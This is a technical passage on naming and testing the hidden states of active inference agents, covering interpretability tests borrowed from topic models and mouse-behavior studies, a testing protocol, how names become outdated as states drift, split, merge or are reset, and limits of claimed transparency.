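In a simulation, researchers know the true category at every step, so they can name each state after the category it most often coincides with, as the beam researchers did with their context slots. This assumes that the right concept is on the list of categories. If the simulator records only species and the agent has a state for large birds, researchers will name that state "hawk" or "parrot" because "large bird" isn't on the list. Outside a simulator, someone has to label at least a sample of cases by hand.

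People can also read the likelihood column, or draw it if the observations are pixels. This works if each observation already means something, as "wings" does. But a column gives a separate probability for each feature and doesn't record which features occurred together. Suppose the agent has used one state equally often for hawks (big and gray) and parakeets (small and colorful). The column gives wings a probability near 1 and every size and color a probability of one half, so it reads as "bird of any size or color". That name fairly describes what the state predicts, but it leaves out that every bird behind it was either big and gray or small and colorful.

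A third option is to supply labels in training, telling the agent which state of one factor holds while it learns everything else. The states then have names before the agent learns the counts, as in a hand-built model. The names will be accurate if the labels were right and later cases resemble the labeled ones, but they cover only the labeled factor.

Researchers could instead give the agent words as one more kind of observation. If someone says "hawk" or "parrot" whenever one of these birds appears, each likelihood column gains probabilities for the two words. The name becomes part of the state's content, and the agent can predict which word it will hear. The words can also change which states the agent learns. After ten sightings of each bird, with every count starting at 1, the words alone favor separate columns over a shared one by 10.38 nats. This method assumes the speaker uses words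 consistently, and the agent learns only which other observations each word occurs with.

The remaining method needs no labels. Someone collects cases in which the agent inferred the state and asks people, or a language model, what the cases have in common. This assumes that the cases share something, and that whoever describes them will say so if they don't. A fluent description is weak evidence that it is correct, since Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) found in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* that language models' explanations of an agent's beliefs and actions could be fluent but wrong.

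### Handwritten digits, with names for one factor only

*Supervised structure learning* describes a program that sorted 2,048 images of each handwritten digit into styles. The researchers gave the program the name of the digit in each training image but left it to discover the styles. The program treated the brightness of each pixel as a probability of black or white, and kept the 512 most informative of the 784 pixels. For each digit, it used the first image to fill in the first style, and added further styles using its usual model comparison.

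The researchers then tested the program on 10,000 new images without labels. It inferred the right digit about 96% of the time, compared with over 99% for the best machine-learning methods. It made no mistakes on the few thousand images that fitted its model best. Bayesian model reduction removed 65,448 of the model's 2.3 million likelihood parameters, and accuracy barely changed, from 96.12% to 96.14%.

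These results support the names of the digit states. Someone who knows only that a state is called "7" can usually predict which new images the agent will assign to it.

The style states have only numbers. The researchers drew the first 32 styles of every digit, which the program had learned separately for each digit. The styles are in rough order of frequency, because the program tends to meet common ones first. Style 3 of any digit is therefore a fairly common way of writing that digit, but nothing in the procedure gives it the same slant or thickness across digits. "Slanted" would be false as a name for style 3 in general, even if it were true of style 3 for the digit 8.

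The model has no styles that carry over from one digit to another, which the paper suggests is one reason for the model's modest accuracy. An accurate name for a style would therefore have to mention the digit, as in "8 with a small upper loop". Most digits have about 50 common styles, so naming them all would take several hundred names. The paper's statement that discrete states assure explainability fits the digit factor, whose names came with the data, much better than the style factor.

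### Testing categories from topic models

Researchers in other fields have measured how well people can interpret discovered categories. Much of this work is on topic models, which use hidden topics to explain a collection of documents. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, so it resembles a likelihood column with words as the observations. People usually name a topic after reading its most probable words.

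*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test called word intrusion. People saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people can pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but if a topic has no clear theme, they have to guess. One topic's five most probable words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight people who saw it mistook "taxis" for the intruder.

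One study compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that was generally best at predicting unseen documents had the topics that people found hardest to interpret. Active inference also selects models partly for how well they predict, so a model with higher evidence may not have states that are easier to name. The study covered only three kinds of model and two collections of text, so it doesn't show that better prediction always makes states harder to interpret.

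Tests with people are slow, so researchers often use automatic coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's main words occur together. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) compared one such score with the judgments of philosophy students on topics from nearly 17,000 philosophy of science articles. Students were least accurate at word intrusion (69%) on topics from the type of model with the highest coherence, and most accurate (90%) on topics from the type with the second-lowest. They did slightly worse when the intruder was close in meaning to the topic's own words, but correcting for this didn't change the ranking.

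People can recognize a theme and still disagree about its name. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) asked each participant to read 15 keywords and seven documents from one of a model's topics and write a name for the category. The participant then rated how well seven other documents fitted that name. If the name is good, the ratings should be higher for documents that the model links more strongly to the topic.

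The researchers measured agreement between participants on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Average agreement on the ratings was 0.55 to 0.71 for Wikipedia topics, depending on the model, but only 0.31 to 0.37 for topics from summaries of US bills. It was 0.80 for groups built from Wikipedia's own category labels, so people can do the task when the category is clear. The low figures for the bills could come from unclear topics, difficult texts or both. Names for one of the bill topics included "Individual Protection Laws" and "Labor Laws and Protections", and a privacy bill would fit only the first.

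Hoyle and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish the best language models from a human participant on this task. Using these models would make it practical to test hundreds of names, although they may also share people's mistakes.

Intrusion tests can use whole cases instead of words. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people read five summaries of conversations from one topic and one summary from another. They found the intruder 93% to 98% of the time.

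### Mouse movements and the naming fallacy

Some researchers who study animal behavior name states that unfold over time, as an agent's states often do. MoSeq, a program based on a hidden Markov model, divides recordings of mice into "syllables", brief movements that last about 300 milliseconds on average, such as rearing up or bobbing the head to the left. According to *Q&A: Understanding the composition of behavior*, the program repeatedly revises the number of syllables, what each one looks like and how they follow one another. It labels each syllable with a number, and people watch clips to name it.

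In *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice*, researchers named 32 syllables from 24 clips of each and recorded how many clips fitted each name. They chose the names before any further analysis so that the results wouldn't influence them. The name "dart forward" fitted 20 of the 24 clips and "turn left" fitted 17. Eight of those 17 turns seemed related to the mouse coming down from rearing, so "turn left" may leave out part of the behavior.

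Publishing these counts is good practice, but they are weak evidence for the names. A count of 17 out of 24 is compatible with a true share from about 51% to 85%. The researchers chose the names by watching the same clips, so the counts don't test the names on new cases. The counts also leave out any left turns that the program assigned to other syllables.

MoSeq's fitting procedure uses random sampling, so fitting it again could produce different syllables. *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* compares how animals reached for things before and after a brain lesion, using one model fitted to both sets of recordings. Each syllable therefore had the same definition before and after the lesion, and there was no need to match syllables between fits. Excluding two rare syllables left three, which corresponded to reaching, grasping and pulling back. Using one model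 doesn't show whether a second fit would find the same three.

Statisticians and psychologists warn of a "naming fallacy", the mistake of assuming that one understands a hidden variable, or has identified it correctly, because one has named it. The warning is common in factor analysis, which explains correlated measurements by a few hidden quantities. It applies equally to latent-class models, which explain them by hidden groups. Suppose such a model finds a group of pupils who are often absent, hand in little homework and get low marks. A researcher might call them "unmotivated", but "often ill" would explain the same pattern. Collecting the same three measurements from more pupils wouldn't settle the question, but adding a fourth, such as visits to a doctor, might.

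The same warning applies to the animal agent. A heron is also a big gray animal with wings, so the agent's three features can't distinguish it from a hawk.

### Applying these tests to active inference agents

Word intrusion isn't much use for an agent that observes pixels, because its likelihood columns contain no words. Intrusion with whole cases should work better, since people can compare images or short recordings. It would still fail for clones, the states for places that look alike. People would need to see what came before and after each visit, much as they see a movement from start to finish in the mouse clips.

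An active inference agent also influences which cases it sees. The beam agent seldom put its load in some positions, so recordings of its normal behavior would reveal little about what its states predict there. A fair test should include cases that the agent wouldn't have chosen. However, researchers can set an agent's belief to a particular state and observe what it does, which is easier than doing the same with a mouse.

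Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Habits with Rule-Guided Active Inference*, used a language model to help name the hidden states of an active inference model. Their model predicts the actions of basketball players, drivers, a doctor questioning a patient and a person playing the video game Berzerk. It has a continuous description of the situation and a "mental state" factor with two to five states. For basketball, the names are habitual play, exploration and switching between subgoals. The language model suggested names like these before training, so the names describe what the states were supposed to become.

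The researchers varied the number of mental states but didn't test the names. In a separate comparison, removing the mental states lowered accuracy in predicting the next three actions by 4.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Keeping the states but starting them from random values or automatic clusters, instead of the language model's labels, lowered it by only 0.18 to 1.54 points. The states help with prediction, but the model predicts almost as well without the labels. Good accuracy can't show that a state initially labeled "explore" still fit that name after training.

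Some of the states have two sets of names. For the driving data, the two states are "exploit" (steady driving) and "explore" (rare or abrupt changes) in one list, but "conservative" and "radical" in a figure. The list includes sudden braking as an example of "explore", but a conservative driver may also brake suddenly. For the medical data, the five states are described as stages of questioning, such as "confident diagnosis", in one list, but as levels of severity in the instructions for the language model. The two sets of names lead to different predictions, so new cases could show which set fits better.

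No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used new cases to test names for states that an active inference agent created itself. The beam study comes close, but it used the same data to choose the names and to score them.

### A protocol for testing a name

Whoever proposes a name should write it down before the test, with a sentence explaining what it covers. The tester then gives people the name and some new cases, without showing them the likelihood column or the agent's beliefs, and asks them to predict whether the agent will infer the state in each case. The cases have to include some in which the agent doesn't infer it.

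Suppose the test has 80 sightings, ten of each of the eight animals, and the agent infers the state for every hawk and parrot but for no other animal. The table shows how three names would score if people applied them perfectly.

| Proposed name | State's cases that fit the name | Fitting cases assigned to the state | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 10 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 70 of 80 |
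| Bird | 20 of 20 | 20 of 40 | 60 of 80 |
| Large bird | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 |

A tester who looked only at hawks would find that the agent always infers the state, and might wrongly accept the name "hawk". A tester who looked only at the state's own cases, as the mouse researchers did with their clips, might wrongly accept "bird". The total number of correct predictions can also mislead, because someone who always answered "no" would get 60 of 80 right, the same score as someone using "bird". Testers can also shuffle the names among the states as a control. If people predict just as well with the shuffled names, the original names weren't helping.

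Random cases can miss rare exceptions. Even if a name fits all 24 clips of a syllable, it could still be wrong for up to about 12% of the syllable's cases, at 95% confidence. The tester should therefore also look for counterexamples, especially cases where two plausible names disagree. For example, a small gray pigeon separates "bird" from "large bird", and a beam with a bolted left end separates "clamped left" from "fixed at the left end". The mixing test that Prouteau and colleagues developed for topics could also help. People would see cases from one state, or from two similar states, and judge whether they were looking at one category or two. If they can't tell, the two states may not need different names, unless they differ in something the cases don't include.

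The next test is to set the state by hand, keep everything else the same, and compare the agent's behavior with what the name implies. If slot 2 means "clamped left", an agent whose goal is to bend the beam should move the load toward the free right end. If it doesn't, the name may be wrong, or the agent may have learned the wrong thing about left-clamped beams. Running the model forward and checking its predicted sensor readings can help distinguish these explanations. It can also distinguish names that imply the same action, such as those for loads from the left and from the right.

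The tester should then train the agent several times, match the states between runs by relabelling, and repeat the tests. When the animal agent had to learn all four birds, two runs missed a bird, so names copied from a good run would have been partly wrong for those two. Agreement between runs shows that a state isn't an accident of one run, but it doesn't prove that the name is right, because a program given the same examples in the same order may produce the same badly named state each time.

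The tester must set a pass mark in advance and accept "no good name" as a result. People and language models will usually produce a label when they are required to. To check for this, the tester can include a few fake states made of randomly chosen cases. If these also receive confident names, the names for the real states deserve less trust. Some real states, such as the handwriting styles that appeared only once or twice, will have too few cases for a proper test. A state that fails can keep its number, along with a few typical cases and the exceptions that ruled out the proposed names.

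## What happens to a name when the state space changes

A test can show that a name fits a state at the time. The agent usually keeps learning afterward, and both the state and its neighbors may change. Whether the name still fits depends on the kind of change.

### Gradual drift

Suppose birds differ only in size, and someone has tested a state and named it "large bird". The state's counts are 18 for large and 2 for small, so it gives "large" a probability of 0.9. The agent then sees 40 small birds in a row and assigns them all to this state. The counts become 18 and 42, and the probability of "large" falls to 0.3. The state keeps its index and name, but "bird" would now be a much better name.

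Whether this happens depends on how readily the program adds states. We can apply the growth rule from *AXIOM*, which compares the best existing state with an empty one after adjusting for the growth parameter α, to counts instead of continuous measurements. An existing state's score, its average log probability for the observation, is then ψ(count for that observation) − ψ(total count), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. An empty state gives "small" a probability of one half. The first small bird therefore opens a new state if

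exp[ψ(2) − ψ(20)] < α × 1/2

The left side is 0.078, so α has to exceed about 0.16 for the bird to open a new state. If α is lower, the old state absorbs the bird, and its counts become 18 and 3. The left side is then exp[ψ(3) − ψ(21)], or 0.123, so the second small bird opens a new state only if α exceeds about 0.25. This threshold keeps rising as the old state absorbs more small birds.

| Small birds absorbed | Probability of "large" | α needed for the next small bird to open a new state |
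|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 17 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 1.39 |

This example is illustrative, not a published result. With α at 0.2, the model creates a new state when it sees the first small bird. "Large bird" remains an accurate name for the old state, but the new one has no name. With α at 0.1, the model assigns all 40 small birds to the old state, whose name becomes less and less accurate. Whoever sets α therefore also chooses between outdated names and missing ones, probably without intending to.

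With α at 0.15, the name can end up on the wrong birds. The old state absorbs every small bird, and after 214 small birds it predicts "large" so poorly that the agent creates a new state for the next large bird. The state named "large bird" then contains mostly small birds, while new large birds go into a state with no name.

Drift is slower in a state with more counts. If the state had started with 180 large and 20 small, the same 40 small birds would have lowered the probability of "large" only to 0.75. Drift is faster if the agent gives old evidence less weight. AXIOM updates its object types by blending their current parameters with a target based on the latest frame, and a learning rate sets the balance. If a counting agent multiplied its old counts by 0.95 before adding each sighting, the 40 small birds would lower the probability of "large" to 0.12.

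A state's name can also become less reliable while its likelihood column stays the same. Smith and colleagues point out that when their agent learns its initial-state prior, states it no longer infers become less probable relative to the others. Suppose it has inferred "hawk" and "parrot" 50 times each, and then sees 100 parrots and no hawks. For a blurred sighting that fits both birds equally well, the probability it gives "hawk" falls from 0.5 to 0.25. "Hawk" still describes the column, but the agent will miss more hawks than it did when someone tested the name.

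### Splits and merges

None of the programs described so far has a command for splitting a state. A state splits when another state takes over some of its cases. Suppose a "bird" state has counts of 60 for large and 40 for small, and the agent then starts using a new state for small birds. The name "bird" is still true of everything the agent assigns to the old state, but it is too broad, because the agent now assigns small birds to the new one.

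The old state's column is slow to reflect the split, because ordinary counting doesn't move the 40 earlier sightings to the new state. After 100 more large birds, the old column still gives "small" a probability of 0.2. Someone who named the state from its column would conclude that it covers some small birds, even if the agent no longer uses it for them.

A split can also leave no obvious successor to the old state. When Smith and colleagues started their agent with only the distinction between birds and fish, its four bird columns all made the same predictions, and "bird" was an accurate name for each. After training, the columns usually described separate species, so "bird" was still true of all four but did not distinguish them.

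Merging, by contrast, usually makes the old names too narrow. Suppose a "hawk" state with 30 sightings and a "parrot" state with 10 merge into one. Smith and colleagues suggest assigning both sets of counts to one of the two states, which frees the other for a new concept. If the hawk state receives the counts, its name is wrong for a quarter of its sightings, and the name "parrot" is left on an empty state. "Large bird" would fit the merged state.

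A name can still fit after two states are merged. The animal agent sometimes learned two or three duplicate columns for the same bird, and merging these would leave "bird" as accurate as before. Someone has to compare what the two states covered before deciding whether to keep the name.

### Resets, reuse and deletion

Suppose the animal agent hasn't seen a minnow for a long time, and the program resets the minnow column to its flat starting point. Later, the agent sees its first parakeet and uses the empty column for it. If nobody has updated the list of names, every plot will show "Minnow" when the agent sees a parakeet. The name became false at the reset, because a flat column doesn't describe minnows, and the reuse then made it misleading. The mistake is easy to miss because the table still has eight columns and the plotting code runs without an error.

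Deleting states can leave the remaining ones with the wrong names. The beam agent began with ten load positions and lost four of them. Suppose the program had removed positions 2, 5, 6 and 9. Positions 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 10 would remain, with new indices from 1 to 6. A program that still used the original list of names would label position 3 as "position 2" and position 10 as "position 6". Only the first of the six labels would be right. The remaining states haven't changed, so deleting the same four entries from the list of names corrects the labels.

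Deletion can also cause drift in the states that remain. If the animal agent loses its minnow state but continues to meet minnows, it has to assign them to another state. The sturgeon state is a likely choice, since it also predicts gray and gills. As the agent assigns more minnows to that state, the name "sturgeon" becomes less accurate, even though nobody changed the state directly.

### A new factor

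A new factor can change what an old name means without changing any of the old numbers. Suppose an agent has learned its eight animals from daytime pictures. It then receives pictures from a night camera, in which everything looks gray, and adds a factor with two states that a person might call "day" and "night". The parrot state had one likelihood column, which predicted a colorful animal, and now has one for day and another for night. The old column had always described a parrot by day, but nobody needed to mention the light when every picture was taken in daytime.

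Whether "parrot" is also right at night depends on how the agent fills in the second column. In the moving-shapes experiment from *Supervised structure learning*, the program assumed that each new shape first appeared under the first state of every earlier factor. If the first animal state is "hawk" and the first night picture shows a parrot, the same assumption would make that picture the night version of "hawk", so the state would stand for hawks during the day and parrots at night.

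The table summarizes the effect of each change and gives a way to repair the name.

| Change | Old name afterwards | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | True at first, later false, with no clear date in between | Test it again after a set amount of change |
| Split | True of the state's new cases, but too broad | Narrow it, and name the new state separately |
| Merge | Too narrow, unless the states were duplicates | Find a name that covers both |
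| Reset and reuse | False from the reset onwards | Remove it at the reset |
| Deletion with renumbering | True, but possibly attached to the wrong index | Renumber the names along with the states |
| New factor | True under the old conditions, untested under the new ones | Test it under each state of the new factor |

### Changing the colors and shapes in AXIOM's games

AXIOM kept its object types when researchers changed the objects' shapes mid-game, but not when they changed the colors. The researchers made each change at step 5,000 of 10,000 in all ten games. In one version, they recolored all the objects and the background, and in the other, they replaced squares with circles and triangles. They ran the same tests on two deep-learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, and compared average rewards. The full results show how keeping or losing AXIOM's object types would have affected names for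 them.

New shapes had little effect on any of the three agents. This is less impressive for AXIOM, because it represents an object's shape by only two numbers, its horizontal and vertical extent. The designers named these numbers "shape", although the word usually means more than width and height. A circle as wide and tall as a square has much the same "shape" by this measure.

New colors often lowered AXIOM's reward briefly. DreamerV3's reward also sometimes dropped and recovered, for example in the bomb-catching game Explode. BBF seemed unaffected, and the researchers think this may be because it had learned too little by step 5,000 for the change to matter much.

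The agent in *AXIOM* created new types for recolored objects. The paper's main text describes the agent as relearning how these types behave, while the appendix describes it as connecting them to dynamics it already knew. Both descriptions can be right. All types share one set of motions, so the agent doesn't have to relearn "falling". But its record of typical situations depends on an object's type, so it has to relearn which motions and rewards go with each new type.

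The appendix shows what happened to the types in Explode, where the player moves a bucket to catch bombs that a bomber drops. Before the change, the agent had one type each for the player, the bomber and the bomb. After the change, the player was blue, the bomb was pink and the bomber was yellow. The agent created new types for the player and the bomb, but it assigned the bomber to the player's old type, presumably because yellow was close to the player's earlier color. If someone had named that type "player", the name would now refer to the bomber.

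Here the agent reused an old index for a different object without a reset. No state disappeared, and the agent's recovery in reward doesn't show that the index had changed its meaning. The appendix shows the types only for Explode, and the published results for the other games concern reward, so they don't show how often this happened elsewhere.

When AXIOM matched objects by shape alone, it assigned the recolored objects in Explode to old types, and the drop in reward disappeared. The appendix lists only the old player and bomber types for the three objects, so it isn't clear which of the two the bomb was assigned to.

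The remedy didn't help in Hunt or Fruits, where shape alone can't distinguish the objects. In Hunt, the items to collect have the same shape as the obstacles to avoid, and in Fruits, the fruits have the same shape as the rocks. The researchers suggest that AXIOM could also use an object's position or movement, but they leave this to future work.

The remedy also depended on people knowing that the same objects had new colors. A game that replaced its objects with new ones in the same places could at first produce the same pixels as one that recolored them. Creating new types would then be correct, and moving the old names to them would be a mistake.

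### Permanent identifiers and ancestry records

The simplest protection is to give each state a permanent identifier and attach the name to that instead of to the state's index. A separate table lists each identifier's current index. When a deletion renumbers the states, only this table changes.

Databases that group matching records already work this way. Tamr's *Examples of Cluster ID Changes*, a page of software documentation, describes three events. An identifier "survives" if a new cluster keeps it. The program "mints" an identifier for a new cluster and "retires" one when someone deletes or empties its cluster. Tamr never issues the same identifier twice. Under these rules, the animal agent would retire the minnow's identifier at the reset, and the parakeet would receive a new one with no name attached.

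However, an identifier shows only where a state came from, not whether it still means the same thing. The "large bird" state would keep its identifier as it drifted. Splits need a further rule because one part of the divided cluster can keep the old identifier. If "bird" splits into 60 large birds and 40 small ones, the larger part might keep both the identifier and a name that is now too broad. A cautious naming rule would be to retire the old identifier at every split or merge and assign new ones.

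An ancestry record adds the history of each state. *TextLuas* (2015) describes such a record for groups of documents on the same topic. The program marks on each group's timeline when the group is born, merges, splits or dies. A group can go missing and return on the same timeline, because the program declares it dead only after a set number of steps without a match. For an agent, an entry might read "state 31, formed from 12 (hawk, 30 sightings) and 19 (parrot, 10 sightings)". A person who later sees state 31 can then find out why it has neither old name.

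If the record includes each state's counts from just before a merge, someone can also restore the two original columns. They can't divide later sightings between them, because the program added those to the merged state.

An ancestry record misses drift, because it contains only events and drift produces none. It can also become too long to read. In a 10,000-step game, AXIOM checks for merges 20 times and considers up to 2,000 pairs each time. Its situation model can hold 5,000 components. A program could log every accepted merge, but a person could check the names for only a small sample.

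### Measuring how far a column has moved

To detect drift, the program can save a copy of a state's likelihood column when someone names it, and later measure how much the column has changed. One simple measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. When "large" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, "small" rises from 0.1 to 0.7, so the distance is 0.6. If the distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the program marks the name for review.

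Which version the program compares against matters more than which measure it uses. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. If the program compares the "large bird" column with the saved copy, it flags the name for review after the third small bird, when the probability of "large" has fallen from 0.90 to 0.78. If it compares each version only with the one before, it never flags the name, even after forty changes have turned a good name into a bad one, because the largest change is the first, from 0.90 to 0.86.

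Even with a saved copy, a large distance doesn't always mean that the name has become worse. If someone names a column "fish" when its probability for gills is 0.6, and that probability later rises to 0.98, the distance for that feature is 0.38 even though the name fits better than before. Small samples can also cause false alarms. If a feature is present half the time, the fraction of ten sightings that include it will typically differ from one half by about 0.16 by chance.

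The opposite error is more serious. In the earlier example, the agent used one state equally often for hawks and parakeets, so its column reads as "bird of any size or color". If the agent later uses that state equally often for parrots, which are large and colorful, and pigeons, which are small and gray, the column will be the same. The distance between the old and new columns will be zero, even though the agent no longer uses the state for any of the original animals.

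The transitions need a similar check, because two clones of the same maze location have identical likelihood columns, so a change in where one of them leads wouldn't affect this distance.

### Tracking states by the cases they cover

Another approach compares the cases behind a state instead of its column. Researchers developed it for data such as customer profiles, where an analyst may want to know whether a group of customers has disappeared or its members have moved to other groups. Spiliopoulou, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2006), in *MONIC*, introduced one of the best-known methods. As Spiliopoulou, Ntoutsi and colleagues explain in *MONIC and Followups on Modeling and Monitoring Cluster Transitions* (2013), it works as follows:

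1. It describes each cluster by the list of its members.
2. It measures how much each old cluster overlaps with each new one, counting only members that exist at both times.
3. It uses the overlaps to decide whether a cluster has survived, split, merged, disappeared or newly emerged.
4. For each survivor, it checks for changes in size, compactness or location.

To use this with an agent, someone would store a sample of past sightings and have both the old and new versions of the model assign each one to a state. Suppose the old model assigned 40 of the sightings to its "bird" state, and the new model assigns 24 of those to one state, 15 to another and 1 to a third. The first two groups suggest that the "bird" state was split, and the third may be a mistake.

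The interpretation of these numbers depends on the method. *Clustering evolving data using kernel-based methods* (2014) calculates the fraction of an old cluster that goes to each new one, and treats more than one destination as a sign of a split. By that standard, the single stray sighting makes this a three-way split. A minimum share of 10% would remove the stray, but also hide a rare species with only a few sightings.

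Tracking states this way also requires storing the sightings. AXIOM learns from one frame at a time and doesn't need to keep old ones, so this would add a storage requirement that its designers avoided. The stored sample will become outdated too. If it contains no night pictures, it can't show what "parrot" covers at night.

*MEC*, a later framework (Gama and Oliveira, 2010), can describe a cluster either by listing its members or by summarizing them. For an agent, the summary corresponds roughly to the likelihood column and the list to the stored sightings. In the example with hawks, parakeets, parrots and pigeons, the summary stays the same while the list changes completely, so it helps to check both.

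MONIC compares only consecutive versions and discards the earlier ones, so it has the same problem with small steps. Suppose each new version of a state keeps 80% of the previous version's cases and replaces the rest at random. Each comparison shows a clear survivor, but after ten versions only about 11% of the original cases remain (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

*Clustering Evolving Networks* (2014), a survey of methods for grouping the members of changing networks, warns that two clusters with the same number at consecutive steps may be unrelated, depending on how the program assigns numbers. It also notes that some generative models let researchers read the evolution of the clusters directly from the model. An active inference agent that updates its columns in place keeps some continuity between steps, but a reset or a recolored bomber can break it without changing the index.

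*A time resolved clustering method revealing longterm structures* (2019) matches a cluster to earlier ones by majority over several time points, rather than only the previous one. If a small group breaks off and soon rejoins the main one, the program goes back and treats it as part of the main group throughout. This could save people from naming states that exist only briefly. But the history can change after someone has read it, so a state that looked new yesterday may later be reclassified as part of "bird" from the start.

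These methods are also designed for a different purpose than maintaining names. The 2019 method is meant to recognize a cluster as the same one even after it more than doubles in size, which is sensible for following a community whose members come and go. But rapid growth is a reason to doubt a cluster's name, because the new members may be of a different kind. MONIC's internal changes are more useful here, and *clusTransition* (Atif, 2021) provides an R package that reports changes in the location and cohesion of surviving clusters.

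### Letting names expire

The checks work best together because each misses changes that another can detect. A name could be stored with a permanent identifier, a saved copy of the column and transitions, and the sightings used to test it. The name would expire if the identifier is retired, if the state moves too far from the saved copy, or if the current model no longer assigns most of the original sightings to the state. It could also expire after a fixed number of updates, in case the other checks miss a change. An expired name might appear on plots as "formerly large bird" until someone tests it again.

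An agent can change faster than people can test names. A 10,000-step AXIOM run takes about 30 minutes, and the program checks for possible merges roughly every 90 seconds. People could review the names after each run, or the designers could freeze a state once it has a name, as AXIOM already does with its motions.

Freezing a column preserves its description but doesn't control which cases the agent assigns to it. Suppose the "large bird" column stays at 18 and 2 while α is 0.1. Small birds still fit this column better than the threshold requires, so the agent assigns all 40 of them to it. The column still matches its saved copy exactly, even though two-thirds of the state's cases are small birds. To prevent this, the designers would also have to raise α or set a stricter standard for which cases a named state can accept.

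## Whether explanations, preferences and safety checks can rely on the names

Outdated names matter most where people act on them. Some researchers recommend active inference for such uses, including explaining decisions, setting goals and checking that an agent is safe.

### The case for transparency

In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) contrast active inference with deep neural networks, which they call black boxes. They say the factors in a generative model are "explicitly labeled", so an auditor can read each factor's contribution directly from the model. They argue that committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem" at one level, because people can directly see the agent's beliefs and how it updates them. *Supervised structure learning* likewise says that explainability "is assured" by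 giving discrete states meanings people can interpret.

Both papers came largely from VERSES, the company that also developed AXIOM. All seven researchers on the first paper and nine of the thirteen on the second list the company's research lab as an affiliation. A company that builds such agents benefits if people consider them transparent, which is a reason to check the argument but not to reject it. VERSES AI (2026) has since announced that it is discontinuing its AI operations.

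Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, divide the claim of transparency into two. "Mechanistic transparency" means every internal variable has a defined role in the probability calculations. "Semantic transparency" means people can interpret the agent's internal states as resembling beliefs and desires. But someone can know that a number is a belief without knowing what the belief is about. Wilson and colleagues add that explanations improve when each state variable in the model matches a meaningful feature of the environment. A learned model may lack this match.

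For people to rely on the names, four things have to be true:

1. The agent's beliefs are explicit probability distributions.
2. Every hidden state has a name.
3. The name fits the state's content.
4. The name still fits after more learning.

### What people can learn from the numbers

The beliefs are largely explicit. An engineer can record every probability in the beam agent, replay a decision, change one preference and see whether the agent would have acted differently. Engineers can also read every weight in a neural network, but a single weight seldom has a description as clear as "the probability of wings given state 4".

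However, the explicit model may cover only part of the program. The beam agent's model receives only the clusters, not the sensor recordings. An explanation of its choices therefore starts from something like "this recording is in cluster 3", and nothing in the model shows why the recording is in that cluster.

A number can also have a defined role without affecting the agent's behavior. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) simulate pairs of agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each agent has the usual array of preferences, C, but a separate module chooses its actions using a table of payoffs, as the researchers state. Someone who had only the arrays might attribute the agent's choices to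 the preferences in C, which had no effect on them. Changing a number in C and checking whether the behavior changes would catch this mistake.

### Designed and discovered variables

In a hand-built model, every state has a name because a person wrote one down. Wilson and colleagues illustrate their argument with such a model, a small maze with observations such as "Cheese" and "Shock". The description "explicitly labeled" is accurate for this model, but many learning agents combine variables people designed with variables the program discovered.

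| Agent | Designed variables | Discovered variables |
|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | An object's position, color, width and height | Object types, motions and typical situations |
| Beam agent | Position of the load | How the beam is clamped |
| Handwritten-digit program | Which digit it is | Style of writing |

AXIOM's designed variables are the best evidence that a learning agent can have dependable names. *AXIOM* describes two matrices that connect these variables to the screen. One uses an object's position and color to predict the location and color of its pixels. The other uses the object's width and height to predict how far the pixels spread. Because the program never changes either matrix, the number for horizontal position can't gradually come to mean something else. It can still become the position of a different object, for example if an object slot that was following the ball starts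 following the paddle.

The variables the program discovers are not guaranteed to match the names people give them. *AXIOM* gives "ball in free flight" and "paddle moving left" as examples of motions, but these are people's descriptions of what the program found.

Designed variables can help people describe the discovered ones. Someone could describe a typical situation as "a small white object near the bottom of the screen, followed by a penalty" without deciding whether the object is a ball. This doesn't work for every part of a situation, because AXIOM also records the type of the nearest object, and the types are discovered. Defining every variable in advance would avoid the naming problem, but then the agent couldn't discover variables that its designers hadn't thought of.

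### When two models must share a concept

The same data can support different hidden states, so a name that fits one model may not fit another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify conditions under which this can't go badly wrong. They consider two agents that make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when the first agent's variable must be a function of the second's. They divide the observations into two or more parts and show that the first agent's variable has to meet two conditions:

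- Mediation: given the variable, the parts are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine the variable.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Any other variable that satisfies mediation must contain enough information to determine the natural latent, because it must contain all the information the parts share, including anything that can be worked out from each part separately.

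Suppose the two parts are two error-free looks at the same animal, each showing its size, its color and whether it has wings or gills. The animal's species is a natural latent because one look is enough to identify it and, once the species is known, the second look adds nothing. If an agent makes the same predictions and its states meet both conditions, those states must correspond one-to-one to the species, although they may be numbered differently.

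A state for "large bird" that covers hawks and parrots fails mediation because, even when someone knows that the animal is a large bird, a gray first look still makes a gray second look more likely. Someone who knows the species can tell whether the large-bird state applies, but someone who knows only that the state applies can't tell the species. Duplicate hawk states fail redundancy because no look can show which one is present.

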